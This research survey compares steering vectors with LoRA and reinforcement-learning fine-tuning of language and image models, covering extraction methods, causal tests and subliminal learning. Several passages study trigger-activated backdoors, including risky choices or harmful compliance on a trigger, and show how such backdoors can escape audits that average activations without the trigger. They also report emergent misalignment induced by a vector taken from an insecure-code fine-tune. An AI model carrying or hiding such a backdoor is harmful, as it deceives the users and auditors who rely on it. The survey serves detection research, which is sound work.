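The simplest LoRA has rank one, so its update is ΔW = baᵀ. For a layer input z, it adds

ΔWz = b(aᵀz)

This is a steering vector b whose strength, aᵀz, depends on the input.

A LoRA of rank r adds r such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the rows of LoRA's matrix A as conditions and the columns of B as steering directions. These conditions are loose, because a term is zero only for inputs exactly perpendicular to its row and changes sign on the other side. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses a stricter variant that sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the k largest of the others, so each token receives at most k steering vectors.

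To see how much of a rank-one LoRA a constant vector can capture, let μ be the average input:

b(aᵀz) = (aᵀμ)b + (aᵀ(z − μ))b

The first term is an ordinary steering vector. The second averages to zero, and no constant vector can reproduce it. If all inputs have nearly the same component along a, the second term is small and the LoRA acts almost like a steering vector.

A LoRA's rank is a poor guide to whether a vector can replace it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 LoRAs on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. These could write in 64 directions, but what they added to different tokens nearly always lay along a single line. A rank-one LoRA can write in only one direction, but the amount it adds may vary so much between tokens that a constant vector is a poor substitute.

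### Small changes to an MLP block

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares steering with fine-tuning by deriving how a small change of each kind affects an MLP block. Without biases, the block computes W₂m, where m = σ(W₁h). Let D be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at W₁h.

If an engineer adds a small vector δ to the block's input h, then W₁h changes by W₁δ, m changes by about DW₁δ, and the output changes by about

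W₂DW₁δ

If training instead changes the weights by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the output for the same h changes by about

W₂D(ΔW₁h) + ΔW₂m

Both expressions are first-order, so they omit squares and products of small changes. The gated MLP blocks in Llama, Gemma and Qwen have a second input matrix, which adds another term like W₂DW₁δ to the first expression and another like W₂D(ΔW₁h) to the second.

Adding a steering vector δ to the block's input h reproduces the effect of ΔW₁ if W₁δ = ΔW₁h, so δ must vary with h. The steering expression has no term corresponding to ΔW₂m, because steering the input leaves the output matrix W₂ unchanged. Adila and Cooper argue in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that steering before the block can't supply any part of ΔW₂m that lies outside the column space of W₂.

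That argument is weaker than it looks because W₂ usually has several times as many columns as rows, so its output can normally point in any direction. For any single token, some δ will usually match the whole weight change to first order. But each token needs its own δ, which depends on h in a complicated way and may be too large for the first-order approximation to hold. Steering after the block avoids the problem because the engineer can add ΔW₂m, or an approximation to it, directly.

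### Steering after the whole layer

The edit can be applied to the MLP block's output or to the residual stream after that output is added. A constant vector has the same effect in either place, except in models that normalise a block's output before adding it. The choice matters for an input-dependent edit, because only an edit to the stream can take as input the outputs of the attention block and earlier layers, which fine-tuning usually changes too.

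Adila and Cooper report that the MLP's output is about 40% to 70% as large as the layer's full output. They infer that steering the MLP's output covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes. But the reported range compares the sizes of the outputs, and fine-tuning may change the two outputs by quite different proportions.

The method in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* edits the stream after every layer:

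h′ = h + UVh

Here U and V are thin trained matrices with a shared inner dimension of 8. The edit has the same form as a LoRA of rank 8, but it reads from and writes to the residual stream. With about 0.04% as many trained parameters as full fine-tuning, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six benchmarks of common sense, mathematics and list processing. People could easily misread this as a result about steering vectors. The edits depend on the input, and constant vectors did worse, as the average differences from full fine-tuning show:

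| Model | LoRA | Edit of rank 8 | Edit of rank 1 | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 |

For Qwen3-4B, much of the drop in score came from ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists. Full fine-tuning scored 77.1, the rank-8 edit 74.0, constant vectors 65.3 and the rank-1 edit 63.6. The rank-1 edit lets the strength vary along one direction per layer, which didn't help on this task, so the model probably needed several directions.

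These scores also don't show that the edited models behave like the fine-tuned ones, because the researchers trained each on the task separately. Adila and Cooper tried a more direct conversion. They recorded the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states at each layer, then replaced it with the linear function of the original state that fit it best. Measured by KL divergence, the resulting output probabilities were often slightly further from the fine-tuned model's than those of ReFT, an earlier steering method. A linear edit can therefore match fine-tuning's accuracy even where a linear approximation to the changes from fine-tuning reproduces the fine-tuned model's probabilities poorly.

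### A function that needs both kinds of change

Even the best linear edit to the stream differs from a change to the MLP's output weights. Suppose a layer computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the target is 2x. The layer is already right at x = 1, where it gives 2, but at x = −1 it gives −1 instead of −2.

Changing the output weight gives x + c·ReLU(x). At x = −1 the ReLU is zero, so the result stays at −1 whatever c is.

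Steering after the layer rescales the sum, giving β(x + ReLU(x)). This requires β = 2 at x = −1 and β = 1 at x = 1, so no single β works.

Doing both gives β(x + c·ReLU(x)). With β = 2 and c = 0, this is 2x for every input.

The output weight affects only what the block adds, while rescaling multiplies the block's contribution and the original x by the same factor. Adding a constant offset would let either method fit the two test points, but neither could also fit x = 0. Full fine-tuning is less restricted than it appears in this example, because with a second hidden unit it could subtract ReLU(−x) from the original sum, which also gives 2x.

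In practice, combining the two kinds of change has helped only a little. A LoRA and an activation edit trained together tended to learn the same directions, so the two were then constrained to write in perpendicular directions. This pair was compared with two LoRAs and an activation edit, each trained alone, on nine combinations of model and task. It beat the best of the three in four combinations, by at most 0.6 points, tied in one, and did worse in the other four.

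### Constant vectors trained with reinforcement learning

Constant vectors do much better at replacing reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained one vector per layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-14B, this meant training about 245,000 parameters instead of 14.7 billion. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

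| Model | Before training | Vectors trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors matched full training in every model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where they achieved about 70% of the gain.

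The effect of a trained steering vector can be very simple. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training, mainly by making replies start with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step". When the model always chose the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector, probably because the vector also affected later tokens, where it wasn't needed.

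Steering vectors can also imitate a model already trained with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such models as teachers and the original models as students, training only one vector at each of 16 layers. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain. The tasks covered mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, so a good opening word is unlikely to explain all the results.

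The best-controlled evidence comes from image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into an image or video over many steps. They fitted vectors to match the predictions, at each step, of public models that others had trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors could differ between blocks and between early and late steps, but were the same for every prompt. The fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. Averaging the activation changes recovered much less.

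Meral and colleagues then fitted LoRAs with the same number of parameters to the same data. The LoRAs had no detectable advantage on any of the models the researchers compared, though they should have done better if the gains depended on reacting to each input. On one video model, they recovered only 69.7% of the gain. Vectors trained from scratch with reinforcement learning slightly exceeded the gains of the weight-trained models, reaching 103.6% of those gains on a measure of human preference and 104.6% on rendering requested text.

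### How a constant vector can act differently on each prompt

One fixed vector can make a model render whatever text a user asks for. The vector contains no information about the prompt, but the layers after it combine it with activations that do.

In attention, the same steering vector can have opposite effects on two tokens because their queries differ. A token with query vector q attends to a token with key vector k in proportion to exp(qᵀk/√d), where d is the dimension of q. Adding the same vector s to the keys of all text tokens therefore multiplies an image token's odds of attending to text rather than to other parts of the image by exp(qᵀs/√d). If an image token starts by giving half its attention to text, that share rises to 73% when qᵀs/√d is 1 and falls to 27% when it is −1.

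Meral and colleagues tested this route in one image model by making image tokens use the unsteered model's text keys and values. The steering vectors then kept only 20.5% of their gain on text rendering and 10.5% of their gain on human preference. The models trained with reinforcement learning also lost most of their gains in the same test, so they seem to rely on the same route.

A constant vector can even produce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that made Gemma choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. They added the vector to the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. When they restored that token's original queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working, which suggests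 that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger.

This also explains why the choice of layer matters. When a vector is added near the output, few layers remain that could make its effect depend on the prompt. Cai and colleagues found that constant vectors worked well in lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, while LoRA and full training of the same late layers still worked. When they let the strength of each late vector vary with the token's activation, results improved at all four late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not give this improvement, so the gain came from the varying strength, not the extra parameters.

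Anyone replacing a weight change with a steering vector can compare a constant vector with one at the same layer whose strength varies with the input. If the variable one does clearly better, the weight change depends on the input in a way the later layers can't supply.

### Tasks where a gap remains

Constant vectors do worse when the teacher differs more from the student. When Cai and colleagues used teachers that had not been trained by reinforcement learning, the vectors recovered much less, and some runs collapsed. Full training, LoRA and vectors performed about equally when the gap between teacher and student was small, but when it was large, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then vectors.

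Supervised fine-tuning on something new leaves a similar gap in image models. DreamBooth teaches an image generator a new subject from a few pictures. Vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people, and 73% to 95% for four other subjects. LoRAs of the same size did better here. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model toward what it can already compute, which would explain why a constant vector is enough there. A new face requires information the original model lacks.

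*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) describes a task with geometric constraints where steering along one shared direction was unreliable but LoRA substantially improved the output. The paper suggests that the model relies on several context-dependent features.

Some successful steering interventions also can't be reproduced by adding a constant vector to the weights. Wang and colleagues' trained vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on three kinds of task. In one task, the model used distances to "City 12345" to learn which real city that code name stood for. Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name's tokens, whereas a bias would add it at every token. Converting this intervention into a weight change would require a component that detects the code name, such as the input side of a LoRA.

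Steering vectors can recover most of the reward gain from training without closely reproducing the trained model's outputs. In the image model trained to render text, the vectors recovered 94.4% of the gain but closed only 68.9% of the squared difference between the original and trained models' predictions. In the model trained on human preferences, they recovered 90.8% of the gain and closed 88.4% of the difference.

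Different vectors can also produce similar results. Two sets that Meral and colleagues fitted to the text-rendering model from different starting points had a cosine similarity of only 0.33, yet increased reward by almost the same amount. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets in turn, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. On a science test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. However, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports two vectors, each trained at a single layer to be perpendicular to the original there, and neither performed as well as the original. Still, a vector that works as a replacement may point in a quite different direction from the change that training made.

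## Extracting an activation direction from a fine-tuned model

The simplest way to find the direction in which fine-tuning moved a model's activations is to run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and average the differences in their activations. An engineer can also compute directions from the weight change, or measure how the activations respond as a LoRA is gradually scaled up from zero.

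### Averaging activation differences

For each token, the activation difference at a chosen layer is

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

and the extracted vector v is the average of δ over tokens and prompts. Both models read the same texts, so differences in topic, which can contaminate an ordinary difference in means, cancel out. Everything that training changed remains, however, including tone and formatting.

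Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 6,000 of the coding requests without the answers. They averaged δ over each prompt's tokens and then over the prompts, so that longer prompts would not get more weight. When they added the resulting vectors to the original model at three times their measured length, it gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, as the fine-tuned model did.

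An engineer who lacks the training prompts can use other text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, average the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, following earlier work that found the differences strongest there. If the two models are given different system prompts, the vector will also include the effect of that difference.

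The best layer and strength vary even for one base model. With Qwen2.5-7B, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* used a vector from layer 10 at strength 0.6 for a student trained on number sequences, but one from layer 23 at strength 7 for a student trained on code. Cao and colleagues found the strongest effects in middle to late layers. Raising the strength increased the behaviour at first, then reduced it as the text degenerated. The engineer therefore has to search for good settings and should test the final choice on prompts not used in the search.

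Adding vectors at several layers can count the same change more than once. Suppose training adds 2 units along some direction at layer 10 and nothing later. The residual stream carries those 2 units forward, so the measured difference is also 2 at layers 11 and 12. Adding all three vectors would put 6 units into the stream. Meral and colleagues avoid this by measuring the difference one layer at a time, in order, with the vectors from earlier layers already added to the base model.

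Even a carefully measured average can be a poor steering vector. In Meral and colleagues' eight image and video models, the averages recovered only 12% to 79% of the reward gain from reinforcement learning. Vectors fitted to the trained models' predictions recovered far more. In a model trained on human preferences, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short. Lengthening it raised its gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. In a model trained to render text, the average had the wrong direction. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average kept 96% of their gain, so rescaling the average could not have matched them. Averaging gives the most weight to the largest activation changes, which may not be the ones that affect the result.

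### Reading directions from the weights

For a rank-one LoRA, baᵀ, the engineer can read the direction b without running the model. At higher ranks, the columns of B are less informative than they seem. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so the same weight change can have many different sets of columns, and a single column need not have a meaning of its own.

Splitting ΔW into input patterns pᵢ, output directions uᵢ and gains σᵢ, by the singular value decomposition, removes most of this ambiguity:

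ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢpᵢᵀ

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) computes this from the difference between the two models' weights, so the method works after full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. The paper keeps the 20 directions with the largest gains from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix, or 40 per layer. Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and pᵢ leaves their product unchanged, so an engineer steering with uᵢ has to try both signs. A large gain doesn't mean the model uses the direction often, because the input pattern may be rare.

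This method covers only the matrices that write to the residual stream. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, the other matrices in a block read from the stream and output to the block's internal units, so the engineer can't add their output directions to the stream. The method therefore can't extract a direction from a fine-tune that changed only those matrices.

A direction can be easy to interpret and still fail to steer the model. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one LoRAs on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1. The LoRAs recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. Each LoRA multiplies its direction by one number per token, which gives 448 numbers per token across the model. Some of these numbers were easy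 to interpret, such as one that was consistently high on the word "Wait".

Steering with the extracted directions was inconclusive. Noticeable effects often required more than 50 times the normal strength, at which point the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. One likely reason is that the improvement is spread over hundreds of small updates. The LoRAs on the MLP's gate matrices also had the largest average effect on the output, and those matrices don't write to the residual stream.

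### Differentiating with respect to the adapter's strength

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, treat the strength of a LoRA as a variable s:

W(s) = W + sΔW

At s = 0 this is the base model, and at s = 1 the LoRA is fully on. Let h(x, s) be the activation at some layer for input x. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The derivative acts as a steering vector, but it depends on x. Kunda and colleagues remove this dependence by averaging over M inputs:

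v = (1/M) Σ ∂h/∂s(xₘ, 0)

As with the fixed patches for prompts, the average is the constant vector that minimizes squared error. An engineer can estimate each derivative by running the model with the LoRA at 1% strength, subtracting the base model's activation and multiplying the difference by 100.

The first-order vector can differ from the averaged activation difference, which compares s = 1 with s = 0. Suppose that a LoRA at strength s changes the activation along one direction by 4s − 2s². At full strength the change is 2, but the derivative at s = 0 is 4, so adding the first-order vector changes the activation by twice as much as the LoRA does.

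Taylor's theorem limits this error. Along one coordinate, it is at most

½Ks²

where K is the largest absolute second derivative between 0 and s. In the example, the second derivative is −4 everywhere, so the bound at s = 1 is 2, which is exactly the error. Halving the strength would cut the bound to a quarter. For a whole activation vector, Kunda and colleagues add up the bounds for its coordinates.

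Averaging over inputs introduces another error. The mean squared distance between the individual derivatives and their average is at most L²Q²/2. Here L is the greatest distance between any two activations in the sample, and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. Both bounds apply to activations, so a small bound doesn't guarantee that the steered model will behave like the fine-tuned one.

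For several behaviours, the engineer trains one LoRA for each and gives each its own strength:

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

The derivatives with respect to these strengths form the columns of the Jacobian matrix. Averaging this matrix over inputs gives one vector vᵢ per behaviour, and the combined steering vector is s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …. This sum leaves out interactions between LoRAs, which depend on second derivatives such as ∂²h/∂s₁∂s₂.

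Kunda and colleagues' HeRD-Merging partly corrects for this. For each combination of behaviours, it adds a trained low-rank matrix multiplied by the product of the behaviours' strengths, so the correction is zero unless all of them are on. The method scales the corrections to keep the second derivatives small. Each correction also yields a steering vector.

They tested fine-tuning for three styles, which were answering through an elaborate analogy, using bullet points, and writing in archaic, sophisticated language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training answers for each style. A classifier then checked whether the models' answers showed every style requested, alone or in combination. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three styles. Each method steered at a single layer unless otherwise noted in the table.

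| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, with corrections | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| First-order, plain sum | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 25.4 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Difference in means | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Principal component of differences | 11.1 | 37.9 | 23.4 | 24.1 |
| ODESteer | 9.0 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
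| RE-Control | 11.3 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| First-order with corrections, all layers | 81.2 | 35.4 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| The LoRAs themselves, with corrections, all layers | 92.4 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 79.9 |

First-order steering did better on average than Linear-AcT, ODESteer and RE-Control, although those methods adapt the edit to each input. Most of its lead comes from Qwen. It was 3.3 points ahead of the best other method on Mistral and only 0.7 ahead on Gemma. Kunda and colleagues ran the other methods with settings recommended in the original papers, and tuning them for these models and styles might have narrowed the gap. The classifier checked only style, so the scores don't measure whether the answers were correct.

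The vectors were a poor substitute for the LoRAs on two of the three models. With both applied at every layer, steering came within about 11 points of the LoRAs on Qwen but fell more than 30 points short on Mistral and Gemma. Analogies were the hardest style. Single-layer steering produced them in 42.2% of cases on Qwen, 16.6% on Mistral and 0.5% on Gemma, while the LoRAs produced them in at least 61.5% on every model. An analogy has to fit the question, so the activation change needed to produce one probably varies more between prompts than the change needed to produce bullet points.

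First-order steering also requires a trained LoRA for each behaviour, along with the data and computation to train it. An engineer who can load the LoRAs will therefore usually get better results by using them directly.

### Testing the direction

Whichever method produced the vector, the engineer should test whether it causes the behaviour. The sufficiency test adds it to the base model and checks that the behaviour appears. The necessity test removes what training changed along that direction from the fine-tuned model and checks that the behaviour goes away. With d for the direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

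h′ = h(fine-tuned) + d·dᵀ(h(base) − h(fine-tuned))

This edit replaces the fine-tuned model's component along d with the base model's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the component is 5 in the base model and 8 in the fine-tuned one, the edit reduces it by 3. Setting it to zero would reduce it by 8, far below the base model's value, and might suppress the behaviour simply by disrupting the model.

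To make the replacement, the engineer has to run both models on the same tokens, including the reply so far. The fine-tuned weights in later layers can restore the component, so replacing it at one layer may remove only part of the behaviour.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* applied both tests to students that had learned a preference, such as a love of cats, from a teacher's number sequences. Adding the extracted vector to the original model made it express the preference significantly more often. Replacing the component in the student removed more than half of the effect. In Qwen, neither test accounted for the whole preference, so the vector explains most but not all of what the student learned.

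Both tests need controls. In the sufficiency test, a random vector of the same length should not produce the behaviour. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tests a harmless behaviour, using analogies, in Gemma-2-9B. Random vectors left a summary score for the model's answers at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that invite analogies lowered the score for analogy use from 3.22 to 2.41.

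Random vectors are a weaker control for the necessity test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given vector, so training usually changes the activations very little along it. Replacing the component along that direction would hardly affect the model, whatever the cause of the behaviour.

A direction from another fine-tune is a better control, especially if that fine-tune used the same prompts with normal answers. In the subliminal learning experiments, the researchers trained a control student on number sequences from a teacher without the preference. The control student's activation change had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher's preference vector.

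Petrowitsch and colleagues show why the prompts should match. For each backdoored model they trained, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger highly in the backdoored models, but just as highly in the controls. It had detected that the models had learned to recognize the trigger, which they can do without having a backdoor.

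### Out-of-context reasoning and nearly constant vectors

Wang and colleagues, in their study of Gemma 3 12B, used extracted vectors to explain out-of-context reasoning. This is the ability of a fine-tuned model to draw on facts scattered through its training data when answering questions unlike the training examples. They studied four tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Out-of-context test |
|---|---|---|
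| Risky or safe | Choices between options, always risky or always safe, without labels | Does the model describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious? |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a code name | Can it name the city and answer questions about it? |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | Can it describe the function in words or code? |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Does it report having a backdoor? |

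The LoRAs changed only the MLP output matrix of a single layer. The best layer was 22 for risky or safe choices, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. On each of the first three tasks, these single-layer LoRAs did as well as or better than LoRAs on every layer. The latter almost completely failed the out-of-context tests for locations and functions.

For each of these three tasks, Wang and colleagues recorded the vector the LoRA added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1. The vectors therefore lay close to a single line, even on the unrelated text. Absolute cosine similarity ignores length and sign, so the vectors could still have differed in both.

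To test that, they extracted a constant vector in two ways. One method took the first principal component of the 20 vectors from a passage. The other scaled the 20 vectors from the training example to length 1 and averaged them. In both cases, they set the constant vector's length to the average projection of the LoRA's output onto its direction. On the functions task, these vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. A constant vector therefore reproduces much of what the LoRA does on this task. The shortfall may arise because averaging discards variation in the strength of the LoRA's output.

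Vectors trained directly on the tasks did better than the extracted ones, but those trained from different random starting points differed considerably from one another. Wang and colleagues also built an obvious candidate vector by subtracting the activation for a code name from the activation for the real city or function. It worked in early layers but had very low cosine similarity with the trained vectors.

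On the backdoor task, both the LoRA and the trained constant vector did worse than the original model when asked about the backdoor, even though both had learned to follow the trigger. Since the LoRA also failed, this result doesn't show a limitation specific to constant vectors. The cosine comparison didn't include this task, so it provides no evidence that what the LoRA added to the activations lay along a single line there.

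These results cover one model and LoRAs applied to a single layer. They show that a very simple change can produce surprisingly broad generalisation, but a fine-tune that alters every layer may work differently.

### Behaviours that depend on a trigger

The vector that implemented the backdoor was trained on prompts with and without the trigger, so training could make use of the attention in later layers. An average of activation differences is not trained this way, so nothing ensures that it preserves the backdoor's dependence on the trigger.

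Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by c on ordinary prompts and by c + u when the trigger is present. If a fraction p of the prompts contain the trigger, the average is

v = c + pu

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably have no triggered prompts (p = 0) and find only c. An engineer who uses only triggered prompts (p = 1) gets c + u, but adding this vector to the base model may produce the behaviour on every prompt. The vector would then pass the sufficiency test even though the behaviour no longer depended on the trigger.

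Opposite shifts can also cancel in the average. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by u, toward risky choices, on prompts with the trigger and by −u, toward safe choices, on prompts without it. The average shift over equal numbers of both prompts is zero, even though training changed the activations on every prompt.

The engineer can check how much of the change the average captures by dividing ‖v‖² by the average of ‖δ‖². If c is zero, this ratio equals p, so when 1% of the prompts contain the trigger, the average captures 1% of the squared change. A low ratio means that the change varies a lot between prompts, but even with a high ratio the average may miss the effect of the trigger, because the prompts may not include it at all.

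Comparing triggered prompts with clean ones isolates u, but requires knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) extracts directions this way from image models and acknowledges that the method is not a realistic defence for this reason. Without the trigger, the average depends on whatever trace the backdoor leaves on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this trace largely disappears if training also penalises departures from the base model on clean prompts.

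Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model trained to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The principal components of its activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. The weight change is present whether or not the trigger appears in the text, so its singular directions can be computed without any prompts. One of these directions, in layer 4, separated the triggered prompts cleanly. But it had only the twelfth-largest singular value for that matrix, so singular value alone would not have identified it.

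Even the right output direction describes only what the model adds when the trigger is present. To keep that effect conditional on the trigger, an engineer also has to keep the input pattern, which makes the result a rank-one weight update instead of a steering vector.

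## What else a conversion transfers, and how to limit it

A student that learns one behaviour from a teacher can also pick up other traits, including traits no reader could find in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, a model given a system prompt to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, also came to prefer owls.

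Context distillation also uses a teacher with a prompt and a student that starts as a copy of the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces a trait through the whole process. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations along a vector, and the student learns weights that produce a similar shift. The paper then extracts that shift from the student as a vector.

### From a prompt to a vector to weights and back

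Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and give the teacher a prompt that begins "You love cats." The teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard replies in the wrong format and have Claude Haiku 4.5 flag any sequence that might allude to cats, for example through the number 9 (nine lives) or the character codes for "cat". They train the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, using a rank-8 LoRA and no cat prompt. Averaged over six runs, students named the cat as their favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training.

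Speaking style also transfers. A student trained on numbers generated by a teacher prompted to be a pirate described its typical day as "Arrr, plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing."

The teacher's vector measures what the trait prompt does while the weights stay fixed, averaged over number prompts x:

v(teacher) = average of h(base; trait prompt, x) − h(base; neutral prompt, x)

The student's vector, v(student), is the average difference in activations between the student and the base model when both are given the neutral prompt. During the first 1,000 training steps, this vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's. Some of that alignment could come from what all such prompts have in common, so the researchers also subtracted the average over several traits. What remained of each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's and had almost no similarity to the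 vectors for other traits.

In the necessity test described earlier, undoing the student's change along v(student) removed more than half of the preference. The researchers also edited the teacher while it wrote the numbers:

| Edit to the teacher | Result in the student |
|---|---|
| Keep the cat prompt, remove v(teacher) | Almost no preference |
| Drop the cat prompt, add v(teacher) | The preference appears, at about 20 times the base model's rate |

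Removing the vector stopped nearly all of the trait's transfer. The vector explains less of the prompt's effect on the numbers. Adding v(teacher) at a single token position made the teacher's numbers easier for the base model to predict, but it closed only 32% of the gap between no prompt and the cat prompt. Much of the prompt's effect on the numbers may therefore be unrelated to this vector.

### Why random vectors transfer and some prompts do not

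The researchers also replaced the system prompt with a steering vector they chose. Students learned the vector every time, even when it was random. Within 1,000 steps, the shift in their activations had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the vector added to the teacher.

This helps explain the original result. Adding any vector to a model slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those changes by shifting its own activations in the same direction, whatever that direction represents. If the vector also makes the model talk like a pirate, the student starts to do so too. The student learns a random vector just as well, but without showing a noticeable trait.

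A prompt whose effect no single vector captures should then fail to transfer its trait. The researchers tested 16 animals by steering the base model with each teacher's vector and separately training a student on each teacher's numbers. The better a vector worked for steering, the more often the student named the animal (a correlation of 0.75). Steering with the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the base model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred. The peacock vector steered well, but the student picked up the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two. An engineer can therefore use steering to roughly predict, before training anything, which traits a prompt will pass on.

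Transfer also depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 models of different sizes named the cat, before and after training on the 7B teacher's numbers.

| Student | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.5B | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| 3B | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| 7B | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| 14B | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The preference also did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo, whichever model was the teacher. Each model represents "cat" along its own direction, and that direction has side effects on numbers that are specific to the model. A student with different weights can still learn to write the same numbers, but learning them does not increase its preference for cats.

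### The roles of LoRA and Adam

At the start of training, the gradient on the teacher's numbers has a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. Whether this component builds up into a noticeable effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so a parameter with a gradient of 100 moves 100 times as far as one with a gradient of 1. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so both move about equally. In these LoRAs, a small share of the parameters has very large gradients, which obscure the signal along the vector under SGD. SGD failed to transfer the preference even when the researchers adjusted its learning rate to reach a similar training loss. When they froze the parameters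 with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same scale, the preference did transfer. They add that another team transferred the preference with SGD by tuning its settings, but they could not reproduce that result.

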